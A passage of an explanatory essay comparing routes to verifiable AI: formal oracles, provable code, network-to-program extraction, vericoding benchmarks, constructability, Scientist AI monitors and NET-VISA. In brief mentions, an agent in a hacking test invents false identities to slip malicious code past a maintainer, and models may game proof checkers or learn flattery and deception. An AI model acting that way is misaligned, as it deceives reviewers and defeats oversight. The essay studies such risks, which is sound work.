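Well-founded AI can include neural networks. Russell's example is AlphaGo, a traditional search program that uses networks for two of its components. Whether engineers can prove a property of such a system depends on which components produce it. They can prove that AlphaGo never makes an illegal move, whatever the networks compute, because the rules of Go and the search procedure are ordinary code. They can't prove that it plays well, because that depends on the quality of the networks' outputs. According to FAR.AI's page *Stuart Russell*, the superhuman program that Russell's group defeated was KataGo. KataGo has the same general design as AlphaGo.

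A slot's label doesn't limit what the network inside it computes, either. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which AI2050 lists among the results of Russell's fellowship, describes a network that had apparently learned to consider future moves, which is the search's function in the traditional design.

Systems that combine networks with symbolic reasoning are called neuro-symbolic AI, which Belle and Marcus call a "broad church", and how much engineers can derive about them varies widely. Russell told the German business paper Handelsblatt in January 2026 that reasoning models also combine a language model with classical algorithms that systematically search through many possible steps. But the network generates those steps as text with no exact meaning, so the classical part gives engineers little basis for a proof. Russell also praised narrow models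 that incorporate knowledge from biology or physics, such as the protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel prize. These are also trained networks, and their narrow scope and domain knowledge make them easier to test but not well-founded.

Russell's other proposal, the formal oracle, lets a black box make all the decisions but gives it only valid options. The user supplies axioms and a question. A trusted program works out which inference steps the rules allow, the AI picks one, and the trusted program adds the result to the list of proved statements. Then the AI picks again. Bad choices waste time, but they can't put a false statement on the list unless an axiom was false. Russell thinks such systems would be reasonably easy to prove safe. He said in 2024 that if the only other choices were shutting AI down or "driving off the cliff", people could still use oracles to get safer cars and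 better medicines.

Nobody has to understand how the AI in a formal oracle makes its choices, so the design is closer to the checking route than to well-founded AI. The main difference from ordinary proof checking is that the check comes before each step instead of at the end. In well-founded AI, engineers also have to understand how the agent chooses, because they want to know what it will do as well as that its statements are true. Russell says that an oracle can't lie to people or manipulate them. The design does rule out lying, but manipulation is harder to rule out when a question has many correct answers. For example, an oracle asked for any battery schedule within the limits could pick one that wears out the cells.

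### Russell's argument for starting again

Russell objects to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that somebody delivers a finished AI and safety researchers then deal with it. In his 2024 talk he compared this to an alien spaceship landing on Earth and people having to make whatever is inside safe, which he considered hopeless. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said that adding safety afterwards "just absolutely doesn't work" (Mint, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026).

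The comparison exaggerates how helpless developers are. They choose the training data, can stop and restart training, and can run the same model through thousands of experiments. The aliens would probably allow none of this. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell has also said AI companies grow their systems rather than design them. That seems closer to farming, where a grower controls a good deal without understanding the biology. The alien analogy also doesn't count against the checking route, which leaves the model as it is and inspects its outputs. Russell presumably thinks that route is worthwhile, since he co-wrote the 2024 paper on it.

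He went too far when he also told his audience that researchers wouldn't have to do any testing if they built safe systems properly. The tunnel program is about as transparent as a model can be, and somebody still has to take measurements to establish that a station detects nine out of ten earthquakes.

According to Russell, AI companies say they can't comply with any rule that demands a high-confidence statement about safety. He agrees, but he blames the technology they chose and concludes that the problem is theirs, not the human race's. In January 2026 he took questions for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, of which he is the acting president. He suggested that training a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters may not be a feasible method, because it doesn't support the guarantees people require (Stellar Moments, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice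 Beyond Big Tech*, 2026).

This supports rebuilding only if another technology can both provide the guarantee and do the job, and part of the difficulty comes from the job itself. Russell told Handelsblatt that safety is fairly easy to define for an aeroplane, which shouldn't touch the ground unless somebody wants it to. It is hard to define for a general AI, whatever the AI is made of, because people can use it in countless ways. He would therefore have developers prove narrower claims, such as that a system will never copy itself without permission or advise terrorists on biological weapons. Readable components help more with self-copying, because engineers can look for every part that can copy files. Whether an answer counts as advice to a terrorist depends on who is asking and why, and a system made of understood parts would still have to guess both.

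Russell also has a parable about aviation. The Wright brothers' machine flies in 1903, but a rival technology, breeding larger and larger birds, soon overtakes it. When the wingspans reach 150 to 200 feet, the birds can carry passengers, and most of the investment goes to them. The American aviation regulator won't certify the birds because in every test they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. So the breeders lobby Congress and get the rules abolished.

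The parable is persuasive partly because everyone knows that aeroplanes work. In AI the situation is closer to the reverse, because frontier models are already in use and Russell conceded in the same talk that he couldn't yet tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy an assistance-game machine. Experiments are needed to find out whether systems made of understood parts can match frontier models. The parable does make it plausible that an industry can commit itself to a method without asking whether anybody will be able to certify the product, and that by the time a regulator asks, there may be little else for sale.

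### Whether a large structured system stays understandable

A program with as much knowledge as a frontier model would be enormous, and the rebuilding route needs it to stay readable. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that structure makes even small models readable. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he argues that their readability comes mostly from the names of their variables. Renaming Earthquake to X and Report to Y in the tunnel program changes none of its calculations. X could just as well be a disease that one patient in a hundred has, and Y a medical test. To understand the program without its names, a reader would have to work out what X stands for, and Wentworth regards that as the same problem researchers face with a neuron. He suggests it may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because nobody imagines that they understand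 an unlabelled network.

In programs that people write by hand, we can usually explain why a variable means what it does. Report(A) means station A's report because an engineer connected it to station A, and anyone who doubts this can check. A variable that a learning procedure adds because it improves predictions has no such connection. An AI might suggest calling it Storm, but if the variable also responds to quarry blasts, a reader who trusts that name is worse off than one who sees the name X17 and knows that the variable's meaning is unknown.

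This problem gets worse as programs get larger. One reader commented under Wentworth's post that a structured program with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than a network with 5,000, but that nobody would understand a program with a trillion or a network with a quadrillion, even though the ratio is the same. Another expected structured programs to need far fewer parameters only where science already constrains the model, as in physics, or where the data are too noisy to support a detailed model. Reading time gives a rough idea of how large a program people could check. An expert who can check 100 numbers a day would need about 40 working years to check a million. A team of 40 could do that in one year, but would need a thousand years to check a billion.

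Numbers can also lose their separate meanings as a model grows. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but a weight may not show how much its input matters, because it depends on the other inputs. If engineers add a better predictor, such as blood glucose, to a medical model, the weights on related inputs shrink, and an input that ought to raise the prediction can end up with a negative weight. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) concludes that with very many correlated inputs, it isn't clear that linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks. The 0.9 in the first tunnel program avoids this problem because it is a frequency that somebody can measure at the station, whatever else the program contains. Builders of large structured systems would have to insist on numbers of that kind, even where weights fitted to the data predict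 better.

People already manage some very large structured systems. Pixar's RenderMan computes how light travels through a scene, the GLEAMviz simulator computes how an epidemic spreads around the world, and chip makers routinely verify their designs before production. Probably no one fully understands any of these systems, but each part has a known job, and an engineer can repair one part without reading all the others. But their builders had optics, epidemiology and digital logic to work from. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a joke falls flat or whether a new employee will get on with the team, and a general-purpose system would need a great deal of that kind of knowledge.

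ProbComp's *Probabilistic Computation Project* (2026) is a plan to scale up probabilistic programs as other developers have scaled up networks. Engineers would write some of the source code, and computers would learn the rest from data or synthesise it from natural language. The project's researchers say that such programs can report what they know, what they don't know and why, and that engineers can design, debug and test them in modules. These claims are most convincing for the code that engineers write. As the programs grow, more of the code is likely to come from computers, and the main test of the plan will be whether a specialist can still find and correct a mistake in it, as the seismologist did with the storms.

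Even if much of its learned knowledge turned out to be unreadable, a structured agent would be less opaque than a network trained end to end. Engineers would know that it updates its estimates by the laws of probability, that it compares plans by their expected loss, and where its goals are. They could change the goals without changing the knowledge. With a network, researchers first have to find out whether it contains anything that corresponds to a goal. But if engineers couldn't read the agent's knowledge, they couldn't say in advance what it would conclude in a situation that nobody has tried.

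People who understand every part of an AI system may still be unable to verify that it is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that no algorithm can predict in every case whether an agent made of a language model and a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to some known dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can always find the answer in principle, but the problem is intractable in general, even with a full description of the agent. The paper also shows that agents that are provably safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, suppose two grid batteries share a line that can carry 30 megawatts, and each has a controller proven never to draw more than 20. If both charge at the same time, they can overload the line.

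None of this rules out well-founded AI. The impossibility result concerns a method that has to work for every agent, whereas engineers can choose one agent and restrict it until they can complete a proof. They could cap each battery at 15 megawatts, or add a component that shares out the line's capacity and prove that it never allots more than 30 megawatts. But such restrictions make the agent somewhat less capable. People would expect a general-purpose AI to write and run programs that its designers never thought of, and the more freedom it has to do that, the more it resembles the agents in Franco and Gershenson's proof.

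## Positions in between: using frontier models to write or train a replacement

Using a black box to build a system is different from having one inside the system when it runs, though people arguing about black boxes in AI often confuse the two. A frontier model could write a controller for the grid battery in an afternoon. If engineers then prove the controller correct and install it, the battery runs on a few hundred lines of ordinary code, without the frontier model. But if a frontier model proposes a new schedule every day, it stays part of the system, and somebody has to check each schedule.

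Engineers can spend a month examining a finished program written by a frontier model, and it will still follow the same rules afterwards. But the program contains only what the model managed to put into it. If the electricity market introduces a new kind of tariff, the program may need rewriting, while a frontier model may adapt its next schedule.

Several proposals use black-box models to build AI or other software but try to keep them out of the finished product. Tegmark and Omohundro (*Provably safe systems*, 2023) want AI to write software together with a proof that the software is safe. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (*Opening the AI black box*, 2024) turned small trained networks into short programs. Gédéon and Segerie (*Constructability*, 2024) would have language models write an entire AI in readable code. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, by contrast, keeps a neural network in the running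 system but changes what the network learns to do.

| Position | Black box while building? | Black box when running? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking route, model proposes each action | Yes | Yes, behind a verifier |
| Checking route, model writes a controller once | Yes | No |
| Well-founded AI | Not needed | Only as a component, as in AlphaGo |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Yes | Generally no |
| Michaud and colleagues | Yes, a small one | No |
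| Gédéon and Segerie | Yes | Small networks at first, then none |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Yes, but one that predicts and doesn't act |

### Discover, specify, write, prove

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. They think language models are too messy inside to verify easily. Their plan has four steps.

1. AI discovers the algorithms and knowledge that a job needs. Machine learning is already better than people at this for many tasks. For example, nobody can write a translation program by hand that matches a trained one.
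2. People write the specification, and AI helps them find what they have left out.
3. AI writes code to meet the specification.
4. AI proves that the code meets it.

The third and fourth steps often work better when done together, because a programmer who has the proof in mind can choose code that is easy to reason about. As in Russell's proposal for proof-carrying code, hardware would run a program only after verifying its proof. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

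Tegmark and Omohundro separate learning from execution to explain why developers could drop the network without losing performance. A network learns well because its parameters can change by tiny amounts, so the training procedure can use calculus to find which changes improve the score. This doesn't work when searching through Python programs, because changing one character usually breaks the program. But once training ends, a network is only one way of organising a computation, and they see no reason why conventional software that did the same job should be slower.

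This is true of execution, but that isn't enough for the plan. Anyone can rewrite a network as an ordinary program, a very long list of multiplications and additions with billions of constants. That program performs exactly as well as the network and is just as hard to understand. The plan requires a program that is also simple enough to prove useful things about, and the argument about learning doesn't show that such a program exists for every skill a network has. There is one for adding numbers, but nobody knows whether there is one for recognising a friend's voice on a bad phone line.

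A language model can write the replacement program directly, or researchers can take a trained network apart and write down the algorithm they find.

### Taking a trained network apart

Michaud, Tegmark and their colleagues automated the second method in a system called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry forward a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as their memory. To get a program that adds binary numbers, MIPS first trains networks of different sizes on examples and keeps the smallest that makes no mistakes on the test data. Many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so MIPS next converts the weights to a simpler equivalent set and rounds any within 0.01 of a whole number.

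It then records the hidden state on thousands of examples. For binary addition, about ten thousand recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Two bits have four possible combinations, so MIPS could treat each cluster as a pair of bits. Finally, it tabulated how the pair changes with each new input and searched for the shortest formulas that fit the table. With *c* and *d* as the next two digits and *b* as the carry, it found

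output = *b* xor *c* xor *d*

next carry = 1 if *b* + *c* + *d* > 1, otherwise 0,

where xor gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the method of carrying that children learn at school, in binary. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones that nobody had tested.

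MIPS produced fully correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks, including adding up the last few numbers in a list, tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and simulating an object on a spring. It failed to convert networks that found the largest number so far, decided whether a number was even, or checked whether brackets balanced. The team gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, which saw example inputs and outputs and had three tries at writing each program. It solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19.

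Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. MIPS relies on the hidden state taking a limited number of distinct values, but some networks store information in continuous quantities. The networks that found the most frequent number in a list did this, so there were no clean clusters to label. In other networks the clusters existed, but noise put a few wrong entries into the table. A person could guess the intended formula from such a table, but MIPS searched for one that fitted every entry. The researchers thought they could probably mitigate both problems.

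The tasks were also easy. The team dropped any that its networks couldn't learn perfectly, and no network needed a hidden state of more than 81 numbers. Frontier models are much larger, use a different architecture and are far from perfect at most of what they do. The experiment doesn't indicate how much of a frontier model the method could convert.

One of the successful conversions also shows that a program can be as obscure as a network. Without the tidying step, MIPS wrote a correct program for adding the last five numbers that starts one variable at 198 and another at 483, and updates a third by the formula *b* − *c* − *d* − *e* + *x* + 480. With the tidying step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them up. An engineer can understand only the second version, but a proof checker could accept either. This is an advantage of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan over well-founded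 AI, because their plan doesn't need every line to be readable where there is a specification.

### Having a language model write the code and the proof

In the other method, a language model writes a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) calls this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a description in ordinary language, without a proof. The benchmark has 12,504 tasks in three languages: Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, hand much of the proving to automatic solvers, while Lean requires whoever writes the proof to supply more of the steps.

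One task is again binary addition. The model receives a definition of the number a string of bits represents and the requirement that the result represent the sum of the two inputs. It writes a function and a proof that the function meets this requirement, and the proof checker accepts them or returns error messages. Models had five attempts at each task, or ten for a difficult set on arithmetic with large numbers. A separate script looked for cheating, such as a command that makes the checker skip a proof.

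| | Dafny | Verus (Rust) | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks collected | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
| Tasks left after quality checks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 6,368 |
| At least one of nine models succeeded | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The Lean percentages leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 41.8%. Tegmark quotes the third row in talks, rounded to 82%, 44% and 27%. Pooling nine models is fairer here than in an ordinary test, where it would be misleading because a user wouldn't know which answer to believe. Here a developer can run all nine models and keep any answer that passes the checker, though this uses up to nine times the computation.

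The models wrote code easily and had more trouble with the proofs. Longer solutions were more likely to fail, and most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues also read a sample of the successful solutions. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had ones that a language model had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the model had proved something other than what the task's designers intended. This supports keeping people in charge of the second step.

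These scores are for 2025 models and are now out of date. On an earlier Dafny test, where the program is supplied and the model only helps with its proof, the best single model's score had already risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89% by the time of the paper. A programmer has since added 26 tasks in SPARK, a language for safety-critical software. He or she reports in *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* that a model with 30 billion parameters solved 25 of them on a desktop computer. The sample is small, and its tasks come from the Dafny set, where models already did best.

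The Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and the developers of Lean launched Signal Shot on 20 April 2026 to verify Signal's encryption protocol and the whole messaging app, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). In slides from that day, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) planned to verify the abstract protocols and the individual functions separately, connect the two, and then deal with whole sessions and combinations of protocols. Tegmark also asked for help with missing specifications and proofs.

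In November Google DeepMind did much of this work in four weeks, building on earlier verification of smaller parts. Its AI agents proved central security properties of Signal's compiled encryption library in more than six million lines of Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification, as ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that the result still depends both on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust and on assumptions about the low-level cryptography. The proofs don't cover the rest of the app, so Signal Shot's larger aim has not yet been met.

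DeepMind's agents only had to write the proofs, because Signal's programmers had already written the code and cryptographers had invented its algorithms. The vericoding tasks require writing the code as well as the proofs. Neither tests the first step in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, where AI has to extract a skill that nobody knows how to program.

### Whether smarter models can export more of what they know

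Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export as code. The 2023 paper bases this intuition on humans, whose brains are also black boxes. Scientists can still write down how objects fall under gravity, and no other species does anything like this as well. The paper also notes that if a system has to be about as intelligent as a person before it can convert all its knowledge into code, the method may become available only after people have built the systems it was meant to make safe.

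The human evidence is mixed. People who are very good at physics can write down a great deal of it, but they don't seem much better than anyone else at explaining how they recognise a face. People have written down the knowledge that has a short, exact form. Whether knowledge can be written down may therefore depend more on the kind of knowledge than on the intelligence of whoever has it, so the conjecture could be true for physics but not for face recognition.

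The vericoding results support a weaker claim, that newer models can write more programs and prove them correct when told what each program must do. A direct test of Tegmark's claim would use skills that networks have and hand-written software lacks, such as identifying birds by their song. Researchers would ask successive generations of models to write a program for each skill, with no trained network inside, and measure the program's improvement over guessing as a fraction of the network's improvement. If Tegmark is right, that fraction should rise with each generation.

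Even then, exported software might not compete. Suppose a model has 1,000 skills and can export 200 of them, while its successor has 10,000 and can export 3,000. The exported share has risen from 20% to 30%, in line with the conjecture, but the number of skills available only from the network has risen from 800 to 7,000. Customers who need one of the 3,000 exported skills are better off, but those who want a general assistant face a wider gap between the exported software and the network. That gap will narrow only if the unexported share shrinks by a larger factor than the total number of skills grows.

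### Building an AI by pull request

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon propose to build a whole AI in plain, readable code, though early versions would include small neural networks for narrow jobs. A language model would correct the AI's mistakes by opening pull requests, which are proposed edits to the code, rather than by adjusting a network's weights. Each edit would be merged only if reviewers approved it and it passed automatic tests.

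They prefer review, simulation and heavy testing to proof, because a proof is only as good as its model of the world. They cite SQLite, a widely used database program with 590 lines of tests for every line of code.

Gédéon and Segerie's best precedent is the chess program Stockfish. It was already superhuman before it adopted a neural network in 2020, and it had gained more than 700 rating points while its code stayed about the same length. Another precedent is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by having a GPT model write new functions as it goes. Gédéon and Segerie would finish and inspect the functions before releasing the agent, and delete dangerous ones, such as those for fighting humans. But chess programmers can measure any change by playing thousands of games against the old version, and there is no such score for giving good advice.

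They also estimate how large a plainly coded general AI might be. A person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, roughly the size of Apple's macOS. At 1,000 lines a day each, 400 reviewers could read them in about a year, which a large company could afford. The figure of ten lines per concept is doubtful because nobody has defined sarcasm in ten lines, though "prime number" needs fewer.

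Gédéon and Segerie accept that the crux is whether general, human-like performance requires a densely connected network or whether something more modular can achieve it. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that methods that exploit more computation beat hand-built knowledge, but Gédéon and Segerie don't think this settles the question.

For a first experiment they built a flower recogniser. The language model Claude helped to work out which visible parts make up an object, and separate small networks learned to recognise petals and the central disc. Together these networks detected flower heads with 85% accuracy. On a set of pictures, half of which showed the flower, the full recogniser scored 76%, while a single network of similar size trained in the usual way scored 92% and made a third as many errors. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the modular version achieved about three-fifths of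 the ordinary network's advantage over guessing. Because its components were still trained networks, the experiment tested modularity more than plain code. Claude's list of parts also grew in proportion to the number of pictures, and they worried that it could become unmanageable.

Readers of the post raised the more serious problem that the model writing the code may be untrustworthy. One pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. A deliberate flaw can look like an honest mistake, so reviewers must catch every bug to stop every malicious change. The reader suggested strict coding rules like those of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which require a fixed limit on nearly every loop and forbid functions that call themselves. Such rules make programs easier to check but rule out many convenient ways of writing them.

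Gédéon and Segerie's working hypothesis is that they can neglect deep deception. This assumption looks less safe than it did in 2024. The agent in AISI's hacking test invented false identities to get malicious code past a maintainer, and Gédéon and Segerie's proposal depends on the same kind of review.

Another reader asked for a demonstration with text, and suggested turning a small model that generates children's stories into plain code, then guaranteeing something about how parents and children behave in the stories. This would be a much better test than one with flowers, because much of what people use frontier models for involves language.

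The proposal also has a commercial weakness, because laboratories would have to keep a very capable coding model contained and release only the audited programs it writes. The proposal describes this arrangement as very unstable and not where the world seems to be heading. A company that owns such a model can sell access to it instead. The audited programs will win customers only where they are cheaper, faster or easier to correct, or where customers need to know exactly how they work.

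People already use AI to write replacements for trained models in narrow jobs. One reader remarked that anyone who asks an AI for a text-matching rule to replace a trained classifier is practising constructability. The constructability paper favours many specialised programs over one autonomous general AI, which it describes as too dangerous even if people can read all of its code.

### Changing what the model learns to do

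LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, leaves the knowledge inside a network and tries to make the network honest. Developers usually train frontier models first to imitate human text and then to give answers that people approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that either stage can produce goals nobody asked for. A model may pick up human drives from the text, or learn to seek approval by flattery and deception. LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, is a predictor that learns only to explain what it observes and to estimate how probable things are.

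The predictor's training separates "somebody claimed this" from "this is true". Suppose the data include a review saying that a certain battery never overheats. An imitator learns to write such reviews. The predictor learns to explain why the review was written, which may be because the battery is good or because the maker paid the reviewer. If 30% of batteries never overheat, and half of those but a fifth of the rest get such a review, the claim is true with probability 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.14), or about 0.52. The predictor can then learn from human writing without adopting the claims and goals of the people who wrote it.

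The training also never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. If a bank's customers read a forecast that it will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true could learn to favour such self-fulfilling forecasts. When the wider system has to act, for instance by searching the web, separate code that people can audit carries out the action, and a guardrail withholds answers that it rates as too risky.

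*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team under Bengio, gives the mathematical argument. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and the training does not encourage this. The team concludes that, under stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is extremely small. The argument covers a training procedure, whereas a proof certificate covers a particular program or plan, so anyone who relies on the argument has to be satisfied that the real training meets the conditions.

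LawZero's early work draws on existing models. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said at the launch that LawZero would use open-source models to train its system. He wanted to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models. It is unclear from his remark whether LawZero continues to train the weights of the open-source models or uses the models to prepare data. Continuing to train the weights costs less than starting from scratch, but they may already contain the habits of imitation and flattery that the method is supposed to avoid. LawZero would then have to show that the new training removes those habits and adds none.

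LawZero has begun to receive resources for larger training runs. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components. In September, Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other companies' agents, estimating the probability that an action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high (Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*).

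Used this way, Scientist AI becomes part of the checking route, with a black box as the checker. Bengio says that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. It therefore has to improve whenever the agents do, unlike a proof kernel, which can stay the same however capable the prover becomes. If training the guardrail costs as much as training the agent, a developer who needs it for one agent roughly doubles the cost of building. If ten developers share a guardrail, each pays about 10% extra, plus the cost of running it on every action. But the guardrail can assess actions for which nobody has written a formal specification. This makes it more useful to a company that offers a chatbot for medical questions, which has no proof to rely on, than to a battery owner who already has a proof about the charge limits.

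## Can systems built from understood components match frontier models?

The history of AI is the main reason to doubt that the rebuilding route can compete. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually far outperform methods that rely on people's knowledge of the problem.

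Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computation. Researchers usually work as if the amount available were fixed, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what they know about chess or speech. Suppose this knowledge makes a program as good as a general method with ten times the computation. If the computation that a budget buys doubles every two years, the general method catches up in less than seven years and then pulls ahead. He adds that programs built on human knowledge tend to be complicated, which makes it harder for them to benefit from more computation.

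He gives four examples. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers stopped telling programs to look for edges and cylinders and let networks learn from images.

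The lesson challenges probabilistic programs as well as old-fashioned rules. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and he lists space, objects and multiple agents among the things developers shouldn't build in. A probabilistic program usually starts with concepts like these, such as the earthquakes and stations in the tunnel example. If Sutton is right, a general-purpose AI built on such concepts will do well in early demonstrations and then level off, while networks that learn their own concepts keep improving.

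### What the bitter lesson leaves open

Sutton's examples favour search as well as learning, and people understand search very well. The 1997 chess program relied mainly on search and used little learning. In speech recognition, hand-coded knowledge lost to hidden Markov models, in which every number is a probability with an exact meaning. Deep networks later outperformed those models. This history is strong evidence against coding knowledge by hand, but less clear evidence against systems whose workings people can follow.

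Engineers can also have a computer learn a program's structure, as ProbComp plans to do. This addresses Sutton's objection, since learning improves with computation, but it brings back Wentworth's problem of unlabelled variables.

More computation also improves inference in a structured model. An algorithm that can try a million explanations of the same data will usually find a better one than an algorithm that can try only a thousand. But the gain is limited, because somebody or something still has to correct the model itself. No amount of computation would have made the first tunnel program allow for storms.

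Finally, many jobs don't need general ability. Most of Sutton's examples are contests in which the best performer wins, and nobody had to prove anything about the winner before using it. Someone buying a controller for a power grid may prefer one that engineers understand, even if it performs slightly worse. Experiments can measure how much worse understood systems perform, and there have been a few good ones.

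### Finding nuclear tests among earthquakes

An international network of stations listens for nuclear explosions that would break the test-ban treaty. Each station reports the signals it detects, most of which come from earthquakes or local noise. Software at a data centre in Vienna works out which reports belong to the same event and where it happened, and analysts then correct the software's list. The centre has long used a 1990s program called Global Association for this. The program tries out combinations of reports on a grid covering the Earth and resolves conflicts between them using rules whose many settings people have to tune by hand.

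Russell helped design an alternative called NET-VISA, which resembles the tunnel program on a global scale. Its model gives probabilities for where events occur, how long their waves take to reach each station, whether the station detects them, and how often the station reports noise. The inference algorithm first proposes events that would explain some of the reports. It then reassigns reports between events, tries 100 random adjustments to an event's place, time and magnitude, and keeps the best. It deletes any event that explains its reports less well than noise would. Every week, NET-VISA re-estimates many of its probabilities from 60 days of the analysts' corrected results.

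From July 2018 to July 2019, the centre ran both programs on the same reports. NET-VISA found 86.4% of the events in the analysts' final bulletin and Global Association found 69.8%, so NET-VISA missed less than half as many. More than half of the events on each program's list were not in the bulletin, so the analysts still had a lot of work to do. But NET-VISA also found events that people had overlooked. In one trial, two analysts re-examined three days of data that the centre had already reviewed. NET-VISA flagged 116 further events, and the analysts accepted 42 as real.

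People evaluating NET-VISA worried that it might overlook a nuclear test in a place with few earthquakes, because its model assigns events there a low probability. Engineers could answer this from its score for North Korea's 2013 test. The location contributed −12.7 to the score, compared with −4.4 for the most expected location that year. The total was 821.5, so the evidence from the stations easily outweighed the unusual location. A network trained end to end would not have given engineers a separate figure for location.

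NET-VISA contains no neural network and only finds events of this kind. It shows that a system made of understood parts can clearly beat software that an institution depends on. But that software was a hand-tuned program from the 1990s, and we can't tell from this comparison how NET-VISA would do against a modern neural network trained on the same bulletins. NET-VISA also had the benefit of well-established physics. Even so, it took nine years to get from a conference poster in 2009 to routine use by all the analysts in 2018, and they still used it alongside the old program.

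*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes SIGVISA, a successor to NET-VISA that could make use of more computation. NET-VISA receives only a summary of each signal, such as its arrival time and direction, whereas SIGVISA models the whole waveform and can use details the summary leaves out. For example, five events at North Korea's test site produced very similar waveforms at one station, so a new signal of the same shape is evidence of another event at the site. The quantities in the model still have physical meanings that a seismologist can check. In 2020 SIGVISA was still a research prototype.

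### Helping people build houses in Minecraft

Human goals are much harder to model than seismic waves. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested Russell's idea of an assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft. A player and an assistant build a house together, but only the player sees the blueprint. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each wrong change. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments.

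The assistant, also called AssistanceZero, adapts the combination of tree search and neural networks that DeepMind used for Go. Its network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house. It also predicts the player's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how many more points will be scored. The search uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. In one example, the assistant had built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others.

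The main baseline was PPO, a widely used form of deep reinforcement learning that doesn't plan ahead. In tests with a simulated player, who needed 200 actions alone, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and saved the player 9 actions. AssistanceZero built 27% and saved 42. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to use one noisy score to learn both how to guess the goal and how to act on that guess. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

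The team also trained an assistant by imitation, roughly as developers train the first versions of a chatbot. It learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions and then from recordings of an expert human helper. Real players rated its helpfulness 1.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert.

Structure clearly helped here, but mostly during training. With the tree search turned off, the finished assistant's network chose actions directly and still built 27% of the house. Training with the search had improved the network so much that the assistant no longer needed the search. Engineers can read the assistant's predictions about the house, but they can't derive its behaviour from parts they understand, because nearly all of its skill is in the network. The assistant also helps with only one kind of task in one game, and the experiment compared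 it with small networks, not frontier models.

Laidlaw and colleagues would like to train language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. This training could make frontier models more helpful and less inclined to deceive, but it would not replace them. AssistanceZero is therefore better support for Russell's view of what an AI's goal should be than for building AI without black boxes.

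### How fast frontier models are improving

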